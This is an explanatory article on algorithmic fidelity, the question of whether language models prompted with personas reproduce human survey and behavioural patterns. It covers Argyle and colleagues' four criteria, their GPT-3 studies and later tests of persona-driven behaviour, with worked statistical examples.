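# Algorithmic fidelity: testing whether language models behave like the research participants they simulate

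## What is algorithmic fidelity, and what are its four tests?

Algorithmic fidelity is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a language model match those in human groups. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Out of One, Many* as a condition for using language models in place of survey respondents.

To simulate a research participant, a researcher writes a few lines about a person, gives them to a model such as GPT-3 or ChatGPT, asks a survey question or sets a task, and records the output as that person's answer. The description is called a persona (Argyle and colleagues call it a backstory), and the model prompted with it is called a simulated participant, or silicon participant. Human participants are slow and expensive to recruit, and a cheap trial run with simulated ones may show which questions are worth asking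 them. Hundreds of projects have used the method, according to Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*. Whether the answers reveal anything about people depends on the model's fidelity.

### How a model stands in for a person

A language model is a probability distribution over the next word or part of a word, given the text before it, written P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). For example, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". To produce a longer text, a program draws one continuation from the distribution, adds it to the end and repeats. A persona is part of the earlier text, so it changes the probabilities of what follows, just as replacing "come" with "eat" does.

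Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, explain why the shift might go in a human direction. A model learns from the writing of a great many people, and the writing seldom states who is speaking or in what frame of mind. The distribution that the model learns is therefore a mixture:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the text so far, u is what comes next, and z is the speaker's unstated beliefs, mood and goals. The formula describes picking a speaker who could have produced the text so far, then writing what that speaker would say next. When the context contains little information, almost any speaker fits, so the output varies widely. Adding a persona reduces the range of speakers who fit.

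One persona in *Out of One, Many*, built from a survey respondent's answers, has six sentences.

| Survey item | Sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Ideology | Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. |
| Party | Politically, I am a strong Republican. |
| Race | Racially, I am white. |
| Gender | I am male. |
| Income | Financially, I am upper-class. |
| Age | In terms of my age, I am young. |

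An unfinished sentence follows, in which the speaker is about to list four words that typically describe Democratic Party supporters. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, completed it with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". The researchers filled the template automatically from the survey file. An income of $150,000 or more became "upper-class", ages 18 to 24 became "young", and ages 40 to 60 became "old". If a respondent had skipped a question, the persona had no sentence about it.

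Personas come in other forms too. For a different task, Argyle and colleagues wrote a mock interview with eleven questions answered and the twelfth left open. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues, 2023) uses short third-person sketches, such as one of Linda, a 77-year-old with heart failure who lives in the countryside.

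GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text. Further training makes today's chatbots helpful and gives them one steady voice. Kang and colleagues argue that after this training the "speaker" hardly depends on the context any more, so the mixture picture fits chatbots much less well.

### Silicon sampling

One simulated participant is of little use to someone who wants to know how a country will vote. That takes a whole population of them, and the model's own mix of speakers is the wrong population, because the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any electorate. Argyle and colleagues' remedy is silicon sampling. Let V be the vote and B the persona. Then

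P(V) = Σ P(V|B) P(B), summed over all personas B.

The overall vote is the average of the votes among people with each persona, P(V|B), weighted by how common that persona is, P(B). An unprompted model supplies both factors. Silicon sampling instead takes P(B) from a representative survey, such as the American National Election Studies, by copying each respondent's persona to one simulated participant. These participants form a silicon sample. P(V|B) still comes from the model, and choosing the personas well does not correct it.

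In an invented country, 40% of voters live in cities and 60% in the countryside. A candidate has the support of 30% of city voters and 70% of country voters, so she wins with 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 54%. Without personas, a model that has both support figures exactly right but learned from text written 80% by city people would put her at 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 38%. Silicon sampling handles this case well, because representative personas bring the estimate back to 54%.

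Now keep the personas representative and let the support figures go wrong.

| | City support | Country support | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 54% |
| Model 1 | 10% | 70% | 60 points | 46% |
| Model 2 | 45% | 60% | 15 points | 54% |
| Model 3 | 15% | 80% | 65 points | 54% |

Model 1 predicts that the candidate loses, even though its mix of personas is perfect. Models 2 and 3 match the overall result exactly, but only because their errors in the two groups cancel out. A researcher who checked only the overall percentage (the level) would accept both models and be badly wrong about how city and country differ.

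Errors in P(V|B) occur in practice. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated participants, each from one respondent to the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with those of the human respondents. On a common scale, the persona accounted for 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5-mini's answers as in the humans' answers, and 3.2 times as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The models mostly gave the answer typical of the profile, whereas people who share a profile disagree with one another a good deal.

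Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a more basic fault. Silicon sampling treats every call to the model as a fresh draw from P(V|B). But when they asked GPT-4o the same question 50 times with the same persona, 57% of the persona-question pairs gave an identical answer every time. Even with personas copied from the survey's actual respondents, the pooled answers were further from the human results than the model's answer to a single request for the overall distribution. We would expect this from the formula, because copying the respondents corrects P(B) but leaves P(V|B) unchanged.

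### What the definition requires

Algorithmic fidelity concerns P(V|B), read broadly to include opinions, free text and behaviour as well as votes. The definition by Argyle and colleagues requires a model to match the "complex patterns of relationships between ideas, attitudes, and socio-cultural contexts" across a range of human subpopulations. Because the definition emphasises relationships, Model 2 in the table has poor fidelity even though its level is right. It has lost most of the link between where people live and how they vote. A model could also be a few points off everywhere and still preserve that link.

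Algorithmic fidelity is how closely a model's responses resemble those of the people it simulates, which may have little to do with whether the responses are correct or fair. Argyle and colleagues developed the idea by rethinking algorithmic bias, which most writers had treated as a single slant in a model's output. They argued that one model contains many biases, for and against the same groups, and that the persona it is given determines which ones appear. A researcher who studies prejudice wants the model to keep those biases. Lyman and colleagues conclude that training a model not to produce misinformed or prejudiced output can make it a better assistant but worse at simulating people who hold such views.

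Amirova and colleagues therefore treat fidelity as a validity concept that researchers can use to judge when they may expect a finding about simulated participants to hold for real ones.

### The four criteria

Argyle and colleagues name four minimum criteria that a model should meet before researchers rely on it. The everyday examples below are invented.

The **Social Science Turing Test** requires that readers cannot tell simulated responses from comparable human ones. For example, researchers could ask a few hundred people what they had for breakfast, mix in simulated answers, and have readers try to pick out the simulated ones. The model passes if readers do no better than chance. If people write things like "toast, was late" but the model always writes a tidy paragraph about fibre, readers can pick out its answers and it fails, even if the breakfasts are plausible.

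A response has **backward continuity** if a reader can infer key parts of the persona from it. If the persona is a new parent, a shopping list with nappies, formula milk and strong coffee passes. A list of bread, milk and eggs fails because anyone might have written it, though it could still pass the Turing test, since plenty of real lists look like that.

**Forward continuity** means that the response follows naturally from the persona and the rest of the prompt, in form and tone as well as content. For example, a researcher might offer a free trip by plane or train to a persona who is terrified of flying, and ask for a one-word answer. "Train" would pass, "plane" would fail on content, and three cheerful paragraphs about rail travel would fail on form despite choosing the train.

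**Pattern correspondence** requires the relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour to match those in comparable human data. Suppose that in a human survey older people read printed newspapers somewhat more often than younger people do, and newspaper readers are slightly more likely to vote in local elections. A silicon sample passes if it shows both links at about the same strength. It fails if the links are missing or far too strong, for example if every simulated pensioner reads a newspaper and no simulated student does. A reader can judge whether one answer fits one persona, but testing pattern correspondence takes a whole set of responses and a human data set to compare it with.

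### Forward and backward continuity

The two continuity criteria sound like one test run in opposite directions, but they concern different distributions. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, put it compactly: forward continuity is about P(behaviour|persona) and backward continuity is about P(persona|behaviour). Bayes' rule connects them:

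P(persona|behaviour) = P(behaviour|persona) × P(persona) / P(behaviour)

For a forward test, a researcher writes a persona, runs the model and compares its behaviour with what would be expected of such a person. A backward test needs either people to read the output and guess the persona behind it, or enough human data to predict personas from behaviour. Slumbers and colleagues postponed the backward test because of these requirements.

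A model can do well on one and badly on the other. On a wet morning nearly everybody takes an umbrella, so a simulated participant who takes one is behaving naturally, but a reader learns little about the persona from it. The opposite case, where readers can infer the persona but the behaviour is unrealistic, is more troublesome. In the earlier example of the invented country, a reader sees only a ballot and guesses whether a city or a rural voter cast it. Of 100 human ballots, 54 are for the candidate, 42 of them from rural voters, and 46 are against her, 28 of them from city voters. The reader's best strategy is to guess "rural" for every ballot in the first group and "city" for every ballot in the second, which is right 70 times. If all rural personas in a simulation vote for her and all city personas vote against her, the reader is right all 100 times. Backward continuity then looks perfect,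 but P(behaviour|persona) is wrong because the simulation exaggerates the difference between rural and city voters. So a high success rate among readers means little unless we know how often the same readers succeed with human responses.

### What the authors left open

Argyle and colleagues set no metric or pass mark for any of the four criteria, reasoning that suitable statistics depend on the kind of data and the standards of each discipline. They asked for repeated support for each criterion across several data sources, different measures and many groups. They wrote that a failure on one criterion lowers confidence in the model and further failures lower it more, which leaves some doubt about whether a study needs all four. Fidelity is a matter of degree, but without a unit or pass mark, two teams could look at the same correlation and disagree about whether it is good enough.

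They said plainly that they claimed fidelity for groups and did not expect a simulated participant to match the particular respondent whose answers went into the persona. One reason is that the model's sampling involves chance. Another is that a short list of traits does not contain enough information to determine one person's answer, however good the model is. A perfect model of the invented country could predict that 30% of country voters oppose the candidate, but it could not identify which ones from the trait "country voter" alone.

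Later evidence supports their caution. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on records of behavioural experiments with about 208,000 participants. Adding facts such as a participant's age, nationality and education to the prompt barely changed how well the models predicted that participant's responses. The effect sizes ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and even 0.2 is conventionally considered small. In Suchecki and Florès's European data, simulated answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the matched individuals.

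The original claim was also limited to public opinion and politics in the United States, where the first GPT-3 results were encouraging. Amirova and colleagues see no reason to expect fidelity to be uniform across topics or kinds of people, and want researchers to assess it again for each research question and target population. Most of the original team has since gone further in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025). They consider it unlikely that success in simulating one result, such as the average answer, implies success in simulating others, such as the spread of answers or the effect of a treatment. They recommend validation in every study that uses a language model, against a standard that the researchers set before the study starts.

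## What did the first studies with GPT-3 find?

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues published three studies in *Political Analysis* in which they gave GPT-3 personas copied from respondents to American surveys. They used each study to test particular criteria for algorithmic fidelity.

| Study | What GPT-3 supplied | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four words describing a party | Social Science Turing Test, backward continuity, first evidence on pattern correspondence |
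| 2 | A vote for president in 2012, 2016 and 2020 | Forward continuity, pattern correspondence |
| 3 | The missing answer in a twelve-question interview | Pattern correspondence |

They concluded that GPT-3 had a "striking degree" of algorithmic fidelity on public opinion in the United States. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the results matter mostly as history and for the methods that later researchers adopted.

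### Study 1: four words about a party

The human data came from "Pigeonholing Partisans", a 2019 survey in which Rothschild and colleagues asked Americans for four words that typically describe Republicans and four that describe Democrats. The GPT-3 team took the 2,107 respondents who had stated their party, ethnicity, gender, income and age, wrote a persona for each, and had GPT-3 complete both lists. Dropping refusals and answers that could not be split into a list left 3,592 human lists and 4,083 simulated ones.

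They then hired 2,873 raters through the survey platform Lucid. Each rater read eight lists without knowing where they came from, guessed whether the writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent, and judged the tone and content. The raters then read eight more lists, after being told that a computer program had written some of them, and guessed which ones.

Raters attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to a person. A gap that small would often arise by chance (p = 0.44), so GPT-3 passed the Turing test on this task. But four words give a rater little evidence, and the raters saw only what a script had cut out of a longer text. In a part they did not judge, the young Republican persona quoted earlier explained that he was not a liberal because he was not a socialist, not a socialist because he was not a communist, and not a communist because he was not an atheist.

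The human and simulated lists were similar in content but not identical. Raters found personality traits in 72.6% of human lists and 66.8% of simulated ones, and rated 38.6% of human lists and 39.9% of simulated ones as extreme. Argyle, Busby and colleagues report the regressions behind these figures in *Supplementary Materials*, which also show that GPT-3's lists mentioned social groups about 8 percentage points more often. The differences in traits and groups are small but real, since the standard errors are below one percentage point.

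In the test of backward continuity, the raters guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. GPT-3's lists were harder to place than the human ones, which suggests that it wasn't writing caricatures. Those would have been easier to place, as with the stereotyped ballots in the invented country.

But both percentages are a regression's predictions for a writer who is a white, non-Hispanic woman and a Democrat, of average age and income. In the same regression, the success rate is 9.7 points lower for Republican writers and 28.5 points lower for independents. Subtracting gives roughly 31% for human independents and 24% for simulated ones, neither better than a random guess, so readers could recognise a Democrat from the list but not an independent. These two figures are rough because the regression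 assumes the same gap between humans and GPT-3 for every party.

The team also split the lists by the writer's ideology and compared how often raters called them positive or extreme. They called the similarity between the human and GPT-3 lists striking and counted it as initial evidence for pattern correspondence. Most of the differences in the supplement are within the noise, but two in the descriptions of Democrats are not. Raters called liberals' lists positive about 10 points less often when GPT-3 had written them, and called lists from the middle of the ideological scale positive about 9 points more often. Since people tend to describe their own side more warmly, both errors weaken the link between ideology and tone.

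### Study 2: votes in three elections

The second study used the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each persona contained up to ten facts about a respondent: race, gender, age, ideology, party identification, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, how the American flag made them feel, and home state. The last two were not yet available for 2020.

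The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for". The researchers recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each possible next word. They added up the probabilities of words that pointed to one candidate ("Trump", "donald", "Republican" and so on) and did the same for the other. They ignored all other words and rescaled the two sums to total 100%. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so for the 2020 election the prompt also named the two candidates.

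| Persona, 2016 (shortened) | Trump | Clinton |
|---|---|---|
| White man, 29, strong Republican, Louisiana | 96% | 4% |
| Man, 45, moderate, leans Republican, Texas | 75% | 25% |
| White woman, 30, slightly liberal, leans Democratic, Mississippi | 25% | 75% |
| Black man, 58, strong Democrat, New York | 10% | 90% |

Averaging these probabilities over all personas gives the Republican share of the vote. To compare individual votes, the researchers counted every probability above 0.50 as a Republican vote, so 0.51 counted the same as 0.96.

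| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Error | Tetrachoric correlation | Same vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.391 | 0.404 | −1.3 points | 0.90 | 85% |
| 2016 | 0.432 | 0.477 | −4.5 points | 0.92 | 87% |
| 2020 | 0.472 | 0.412 | +6.0 points | 0.94 | 89% |

The tetrachoric correlation is a measure for two yes-or-no variables. It assumes that behind each vote lies a continuous, normally distributed leaning, and that a person votes Republican when the leaning passes some threshold. The human votes have one threshold and the simulated votes another. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two hidden leanings that best explains how often the votes coincide. If half of each sample votes Republican, it has a simple relation to the share of matching votes:

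share of matching votes = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.90 then corresponds to 86% matching votes, 0.92 to 87% and 0.94 to 89%, almost exactly what the study found. Even at a correlation of 0.94, the predicted vote is wrong for about one respondent in nine.

From 2012 to 2020, the correlation rose while the error in the Republican vote share grew from 1.3 to 6.0 points. Both can happen because GPT-3 could rank every voter correctly from least to most Republican and still put the dividing line in the wrong place. This would not lower the tetrachoric correlation, because each set of votes has its own threshold. But the simulation would have misled a researcher who wanted to know how the country was moving. Between 2016 and 2020, Trump's share fell by 6.5 points among the survey's respondents and rose by 4.0 points in the simulation. It is hard to say how much of that difference comes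 from GPT-3's lack of data on 2020, since the prompt had also changed.

Argyle and colleagues called the bias in the levels mild and gave more weight to the correlations, which they also calculated within groups. The results by strength of party attachment are the most informative (matching votes are in brackets).

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong partisans | 0.99 (97%) | 1.00 (97%) | 1.00 (97%) |
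| Independents who lean to a party | 0.90 (85%) | 0.93 (87%) | 0.95 (89%) |
| Weak partisans | 0.73 (74%) | 0.71 (74%) | 0.84 (82%) |
| Pure independents | 0.31 (59%) | 0.41 (62%) | 0.02 (53%) |

GPT-3 predicted the 2020 votes of pure independents hardly better than chance. The researchers pointed out that these people are hard for anyone to predict, because they are torn between the parties and know and care less about politics than others do. Pure independents are also the only group for whom the persona's sentence about party gives no hint of the vote, so GPT-3 had to rely on the rest of the persona.

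A high share of matching votes can overstate how well the model simulates a group. GPT-3's votes matched those of 97% of Black respondents in 2012, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.31. When nearly everyone in a group votes for the same candidate, a model that always names that candidate will match nearly everyone. Argyle and colleagues warn that the correlation and kappa become unreliable in such groups, so they also report the raw agreement.

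#### How much of this was party?

An American who calls himself a strong Republican very likely votes for the Republican candidate. If a persona includes this fact, a correct prediction may show only that GPT-3 can match candidates to their parties. Argyle and colleagues tested this with an ablation, in which they removed parts of the 2016 personas and measured how many predicted votes still matched the real ones. They removed one of the ten facts, both party and ideology, or all but one fact.

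GPT-3 could predict how people voted from their party or their ideology alone, but its predictions from party were more accurate. No single fact accounted for all of the full persona's accuracy. Without party and ideology, the other eight facts together still did better than single facts, which suggests that GPT-3 was combining several clues. Including state and interest in politics made the predictions slightly worse. The researchers published these results as a bar chart without exact values, so it is unclear exactly how much party contributed.

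The study doesn't compare GPT-3 with the simple rule that each respondent votes for the party they lean towards, which would have been a useful baseline. The task may not have been very demanding, since in the supplement's comparison of models, a freely available one with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) came close to GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

#### One set of votes, two criteria

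Argyle and colleagues counted the match between GPT-3's votes and people's votes in Study 2 as evidence for both forward continuity and pattern correspondence. It supported forward continuity because GPT-3 completed the sentence with a candidate who suited the persona, and pattern correspondence because the vote changed with the persona's traits as it does among people.

The evidence for forward continuity is narrower than the criterion, which also covers the form of a response, because the researchers had discarded every continuation that did not point to one of the two candidates. In a separate demonstration, they let GPT-3 write freely after "In 2016, I voted for", five times each for a liberal and a conservative persona. Three of the ten texts named Bernie Sanders or John Kasich, who had both lost in the primaries. One of these texts mentioned the loss, and it was a natural thing for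 a voter to write. The main analysis excluded such answers, whether or not they were natural.

The case for pattern correspondence is incomplete for a different reason. Simulated votes could correlate well with human votes both among churchgoers and among people who never go to church, yet the difference between the two groups could still be much too large or too small. This is because the correlation within each group does not depend on the group's average. High correlations in many subgroups are some evidence that the model can predict individual votes, but they do not establish that church attendance, race or age has the right effect on the vote.

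### Study 3: the twelfth answer

The third study came closer to answering that question, and Argyle and colleagues called it their most rigorous test of pattern correspondence. They chose twelve items from the 2016 survey, covering demographics, attitudes and behaviour. Using the mock interview format mentioned earlier, they gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven items and had it supply the twelfth. They did this for each item and each of 4,270 respondents, which took more than 50,000 prompts and cost $1,428, compared with $29 for Study 1. For the analysis they merged turnout and choice of candidate into one item, leaving eleven, and kept only the 1,781 respondents who had a complete set of human and simulated answers.

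#### Cramér's V

To measure how strongly two survey items go together, the researchers used Cramér's V. It starts from a table of counts and asks how far those counts (O) are from the ones expected if the two items had nothing to do with each other (E):

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of people, and k is the number of categories in the item with fewer categories. V ranges from 0, when the items are unrelated, to 1, when one item completely determines the other.

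The invented country from the previous section can illustrate what V measures. In a sample of 100 voters, 40 are from the city and 60 are from the countryside. If place made no difference, 54% of each group would support the candidate, or 21.6 city voters and 32.4 rural voters.

| | City: for / against | Country: for / against | Overall support | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 12 / 28 | 42 / 18 | 54% | 0.39 |
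| Model 2 | 18 / 22 | 36 / 24 | 54% | 0.15 |
| Model 3 | 6 / 34 | 48 / 12 | 54% | 0.64 |

All three rows have the same level, and their V values differ clearly. However, V is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of a relationship. A simulation in which the candidate was popular in the city and unpopular in the countryside could have the same V as the human data.

#### What the mean difference of 0.026 means

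For every pair of items, the researchers calculated V twice, once within the human data and once between a human answer in the prompt and GPT-3's answer. This gave 110 comparisons because each pair was used in both directions. For example, GPT-3 predicted the vote from a persona that included party, and party from a persona that included the vote. The mean difference between the human and GPT-3 values was 0.026, and the researchers described the overall match as "stunning".

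A mean of 0.026 could be an average of signed gaps, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, or an average of the gaps' sizes. The human value minus the model's is +0.25 for Model 2 above and −0.25 for Model 3, so their signed mean is zero even though both models are badly wrong.

The published figure is an average of signed gaps, so positive and negative gaps partly cancel. The tables in the supplement list 110 gaps from −0.17 to +0.24, and their signed average is 0.026, which means GPT-3's links were on average slightly too weak. In the 2022 preprint, Argyle and colleagues gave this figure as −0.026 because they subtracted in the other order. If the signs are dropped, the gaps average about 0.054. The human values average only 0.16, so a typical gap was about a third of the size of a typical link.

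Some of the individual comparisons are good and some are poor.

| Item in the persona | Item GPT-3 supplied | Human V | GPT-3 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 2016 vote | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Ideology | 2016 vote | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Ideology | Party | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Interest in politics | Discusses politics | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Ideology | Church attendance | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Discusses politics | Church attendance | 0.01 | 0.18 |

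The links between party, ideology and vote are among the strongest in both columns, which is much of what a political scientist would want from the model. But GPT-3 shows little of the human link between ideology and churchgoing, and it shows a link between churchgoing and political talk where people show almost none.

The comparisons involving age look better than any of these, largely because V is biased upwards when an item has many categories. The respondents' ages run from 18 to 90, which gives 73 possible values. If the analysis used single years, chance alone would produce a V of about √(72/1781) = 0.20 between age and any other item. All the human values for age lie between 0.18 and 0.24, and all of GPT-3's between 0.18 and 0.23. Twenty of the 110 comparisons therefore match mainly because both values are close to what chance would produce. Without them, the average absolute gap rises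 to about 0.063.

#### The levels in Study 3

Good links did not bring good levels with them. The supplied answers, taken as a population, look nothing like the respondents.

| | Human respondents | GPT-3's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50 | 35 |
| Male | 48% | 76% |
| White | 80% | 97% |
| Graduate degree | 20% | 0.2% |
| Voted for someone other than Trump or Clinton | 8% | 52% |

The last row is odd because Study 2 used the same model for the same election and came within 4.5 points of Trump's share. Study 2 counted only two candidates, whereas the mock interview offered "someone else" as a third option, and GPT-3 chose it for more than half of the voters. Part of the accuracy in Study 2 therefore came from how the researchers set up the question.

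#### Checks in the supplement

One objection to the main analysis is that each V for GPT-3 compares a simulated answer with a human one, rather than two simulated answers. Argyle and colleagues therefore recalculated V using only simulated answers, for example the party and the vote that GPT-3 had supplied for the same respondent. They report a highly similar pattern with some added noise. This only partly meets the objection, because both simulated answers still depended on human data. The prompt included the respondent's actual vote when GPT-3 supplied the party, and the actual party when it supplied the vote. A researcher without survey data would not have these answers to put in the prompts.

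For the other check, the researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. The studies used 0.7. At 1.0, where the program samples from the model's probabilities without adjusting them, the mean difference in V was almost unchanged. Near zero, where GPT-3 nearly always gives its most probable answer, the links became too strong on average, and it labelled every respondent white. The researchers ran each setting once rather than picking the best of several runs. They took the result as some evidence that the pattern survives changes in the set-up. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) later examined this question by repeating the Study 3 comparison in 66 configurations.

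## How is it tested whether behaviour follows from the persona?

When GPT-3 finished the sentence "I voted for" with a suitable candidate, Argyle and colleagues counted this as evidence of forward continuity. Other tests of whether behaviour follows from a persona require more, and a model can pass some and fail others. In an invented example, the persona is a retired teacher who is careful with money. Her kettle has broken, and the researcher asks for one word, "repair" or "replace".

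| What the behaviour has to fit | Example of a pass |
|---|---|
| The form of the task | She answers with one of the two words. |
| Traits that the persona states | She chooses "repair". |
| What those traits imply | Offered a cheaper repair on a weekday morning, she takes it, since retired people are usually free then. |
| Her behaviour at other times and in other tasks | Twenty questions later, while planning a holiday, she still compares prices. |

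Current models rarely fail on form. In the European survey simulation by Suchecki and Florès, GPT-5-mini gave a usable answer 209,999 times out of 210,000. These answers still depended far too heavily on the persona, so success on form is little evidence that the content is right. Most tests cover stated traits because they are the easiest to check. Implied traits are closer to what social scientists need, since they simulate people to learn something the persona doesn't already contain.

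### The basic procedure

Forward continuity concerns P(behaviour|persona), so a test has to compare that distribution for at least two personas.

1. Choose personas that differ in one trait and are otherwise the same.
2. Write down how their behaviour should differ before running the model. Otherwise almost any result can look natural afterwards. Slumbers and colleagues chose "purposefully unsubtle" personas, selfish and cooperative players of a game, to make the prediction obvious.
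3. Keep the task, the model, its settings and the rest of the prompt fixed.
4. Run each persona many times, in a new conversation each time.
5. Compare the results as distributions, looking at their spread and overlap as well as their averages.

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind. Their personas were adults with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and a control condition had no persona. They wrote each persona in three ways and ran each version 50 times on each of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. In each of the 3,473 usable conversations, the model described a typical workday in the first person and filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three language models then rated the workday description on the observer's version of the questionnaire, without seeing the persona.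 To check these ratings, five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average scores agreed closely with those of the rating models.

| Persona | Self-report, mean (SD) | Observer rating, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 (4.5) | 2.2 (1.8) |
| Low | 1.2 (1.5) | 0.4 (1.9) |
| Moderate | 18.5 (4.0) | 15.6 (3.8) |
| High | 29.0 (2.6) | 20.0 (2.7) |

Both measures put the three personas in the right order, but the self-reports separate moderate from high more clearly. The gap between the two is about 3.1 standard deviations in the self-reports and 1.3 in the observer ratings. If the scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen "high" questionnaire scores higher than a "moderate" one 99% of the time, compared with about 83% for workdays.

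A simulated participant's questionnaire answers can be a poor guide to how it behaves. In the control condition, models without a persona rated themselves almost as high as models with the moderate persona did, but the workdays they described showed hardly any symptoms.

The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports, but this share would have been smaller if the researchers had chosen personas that were more alike. Prompt wording accounted for only 0.5%, yet it had a sizeable effect in the middle of the scale. The moderate persona scored 21.1 when the prompt described the symptoms in prose and 15.1 when it gave them as ratings out of seven. It is hard to hold everything but the trait fixed. The researchers intended these two versions to be equivalent, but the second describes the symptoms as "mild" and the person as "generally functional".

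Repeating runs also has a limit, because runs of one persona vary less than people who fit it. When Suchecki and Florès repeated questions to GPT-5-mini with the same persona, the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among people that the persona leaves unexplained. More runs give a better estimate of how the model responds to a persona, but they don't show how much people with that persona differ.

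### Harder versions of the test

Graded personas can show whether behaviour changes in proportion to the trait. In the ADHD experiment, the observer ratings rose by 15 points from the low to the moderate persona, but by only 4 from the moderate to the high one. Comparing only the two extremes would have missed this flattening. It may not be an error, since visible symptoms might also level off in people, but only human data could show whether they do.

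Another way to make the test harder is to imply a trait without naming it. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, used both explicit and implicit prompts. Before a discussion of immigration, an explicit prompt would be "You support immigration" and an implicit one would be "You are a liberal Democrat". The implicit prompt requires the model to infer a view on immigration from party and ideology, so an appropriate response is better evidence that the model has learned how they are related.

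Researchers can also remove part of a persona, as Argyle and colleagues did with party and ideology. If the behaviour depended on that part, it should change. But some answers change between runs even when the prompt is the same, so the experiment needs a baseline. Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential facts for each question and found that 52.9% of GPT-5-mini's answers changed. With identical prompts, 29.5% of pairs of answers differed, so only the excess over that figure is evidence that withholding the facts had an effect. To check whether the shorter prompt might be responsible, they kept the three lines but replaced their contents with "not recorded", and the results were nearly the same.

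A researcher could also shuffle incomes among the simulated participants at random, leaving the sample with as many rich and poor people as before. Any behaviour that depends on income should then follow the new incomes. However, some of the resulting people are implausible, such as a student with a banker's salary. Shuffling the order of the sentences in each persona avoids this problem, and should not change the behaviour. Suchecki and Florès kept the order fixed, with personal values immediately before the question, and acknowledge that this may have affected their results.

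### Does a pass show more than obedience?

The high-ADHD persona describes someone who is easily distracted, forgets appointments and often interrupts others. The raters then looked for ADHD symptoms in what the model wrote. Any symptoms they found may only show that the model followed this description.

Testing whether a selfish persona acts selfishly is what experimenters call a manipulation check. Suppose researchers want to know whether sadness makes people spend more. They show some participants a sad film and ask them how they feel. If the participants say they feel sad, the film worked, but the researchers haven't yet learned anything about spending. Similarly, selfish behaviour from a selfish persona shows that the prompt worked, but not that the model can predict what selfish people do when the answer isn't obvious.

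The usual reply is that following the persona is still a necessary condition. If personas described as selfish share as much as those described as generous, the simulation can't be used to study selfishness, and it is better to find this out before running an expensive study. This is a good reply, but it justifies using the test only to reject models.

Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. How far a pass should raise our confidence depends on the ratio

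P(pass | the model simulates people well) / P(pass | the model only follows instructions)

If a good simulator and an instruction-follower would both pass an obvious test 95% of the time, the ratio of their pass rates is 1, and a pass doesn't help us distinguish them. Suppose that on a test with an implied trait, the good simulator would pass 90% of the time and the instruction-follower 45%. A pass then doubles the odds that the model is a good simulator. (These percentages are invented.) Failing the obvious test would be a bad sign for either kind of model.

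The necessary condition also doesn't require the model to match its persona every time, since a person who describes himself as careful with money sometimes wastes it. The persona should change the probabilities of different actions. If it determines the action every time, the behaviour no longer follows from it in the way human behaviour would.

### Over-determined personas

Suchecki and Florès's November 2026 paper is about this kind of excess. Each of their personas had 31 attributes: the country, nine facts about the person's circumstances and 21 personal values, such as how important it was to the respondent to care for nature. For each question, they used a regression to predict the answers from these attributes, separately for people and for each model. They then calculated

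variation explained by the persona = R² × variance of the model's answers / variance of the human answers

R² is the share of a source's variance that the regression predicts. Multiplying R² by the ratio of the source's variance to the human variance puts people and models on one scale, where 1 is the total variance in the human answers.

| | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
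| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Suchecki and Florès use the term "over-determination" for the persona's outsized influence on the models' answers. People who fit the same persona still answer differently because of their personal histories, their mood on the day, errors in answering and much else. The models' answers lack most of this variation.

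Noise in survey answers makes people look less predictable than they are. But to explain the whole gap in predictability between people and models on a typical question, noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in human answers, which is far more than researchers normally assume.

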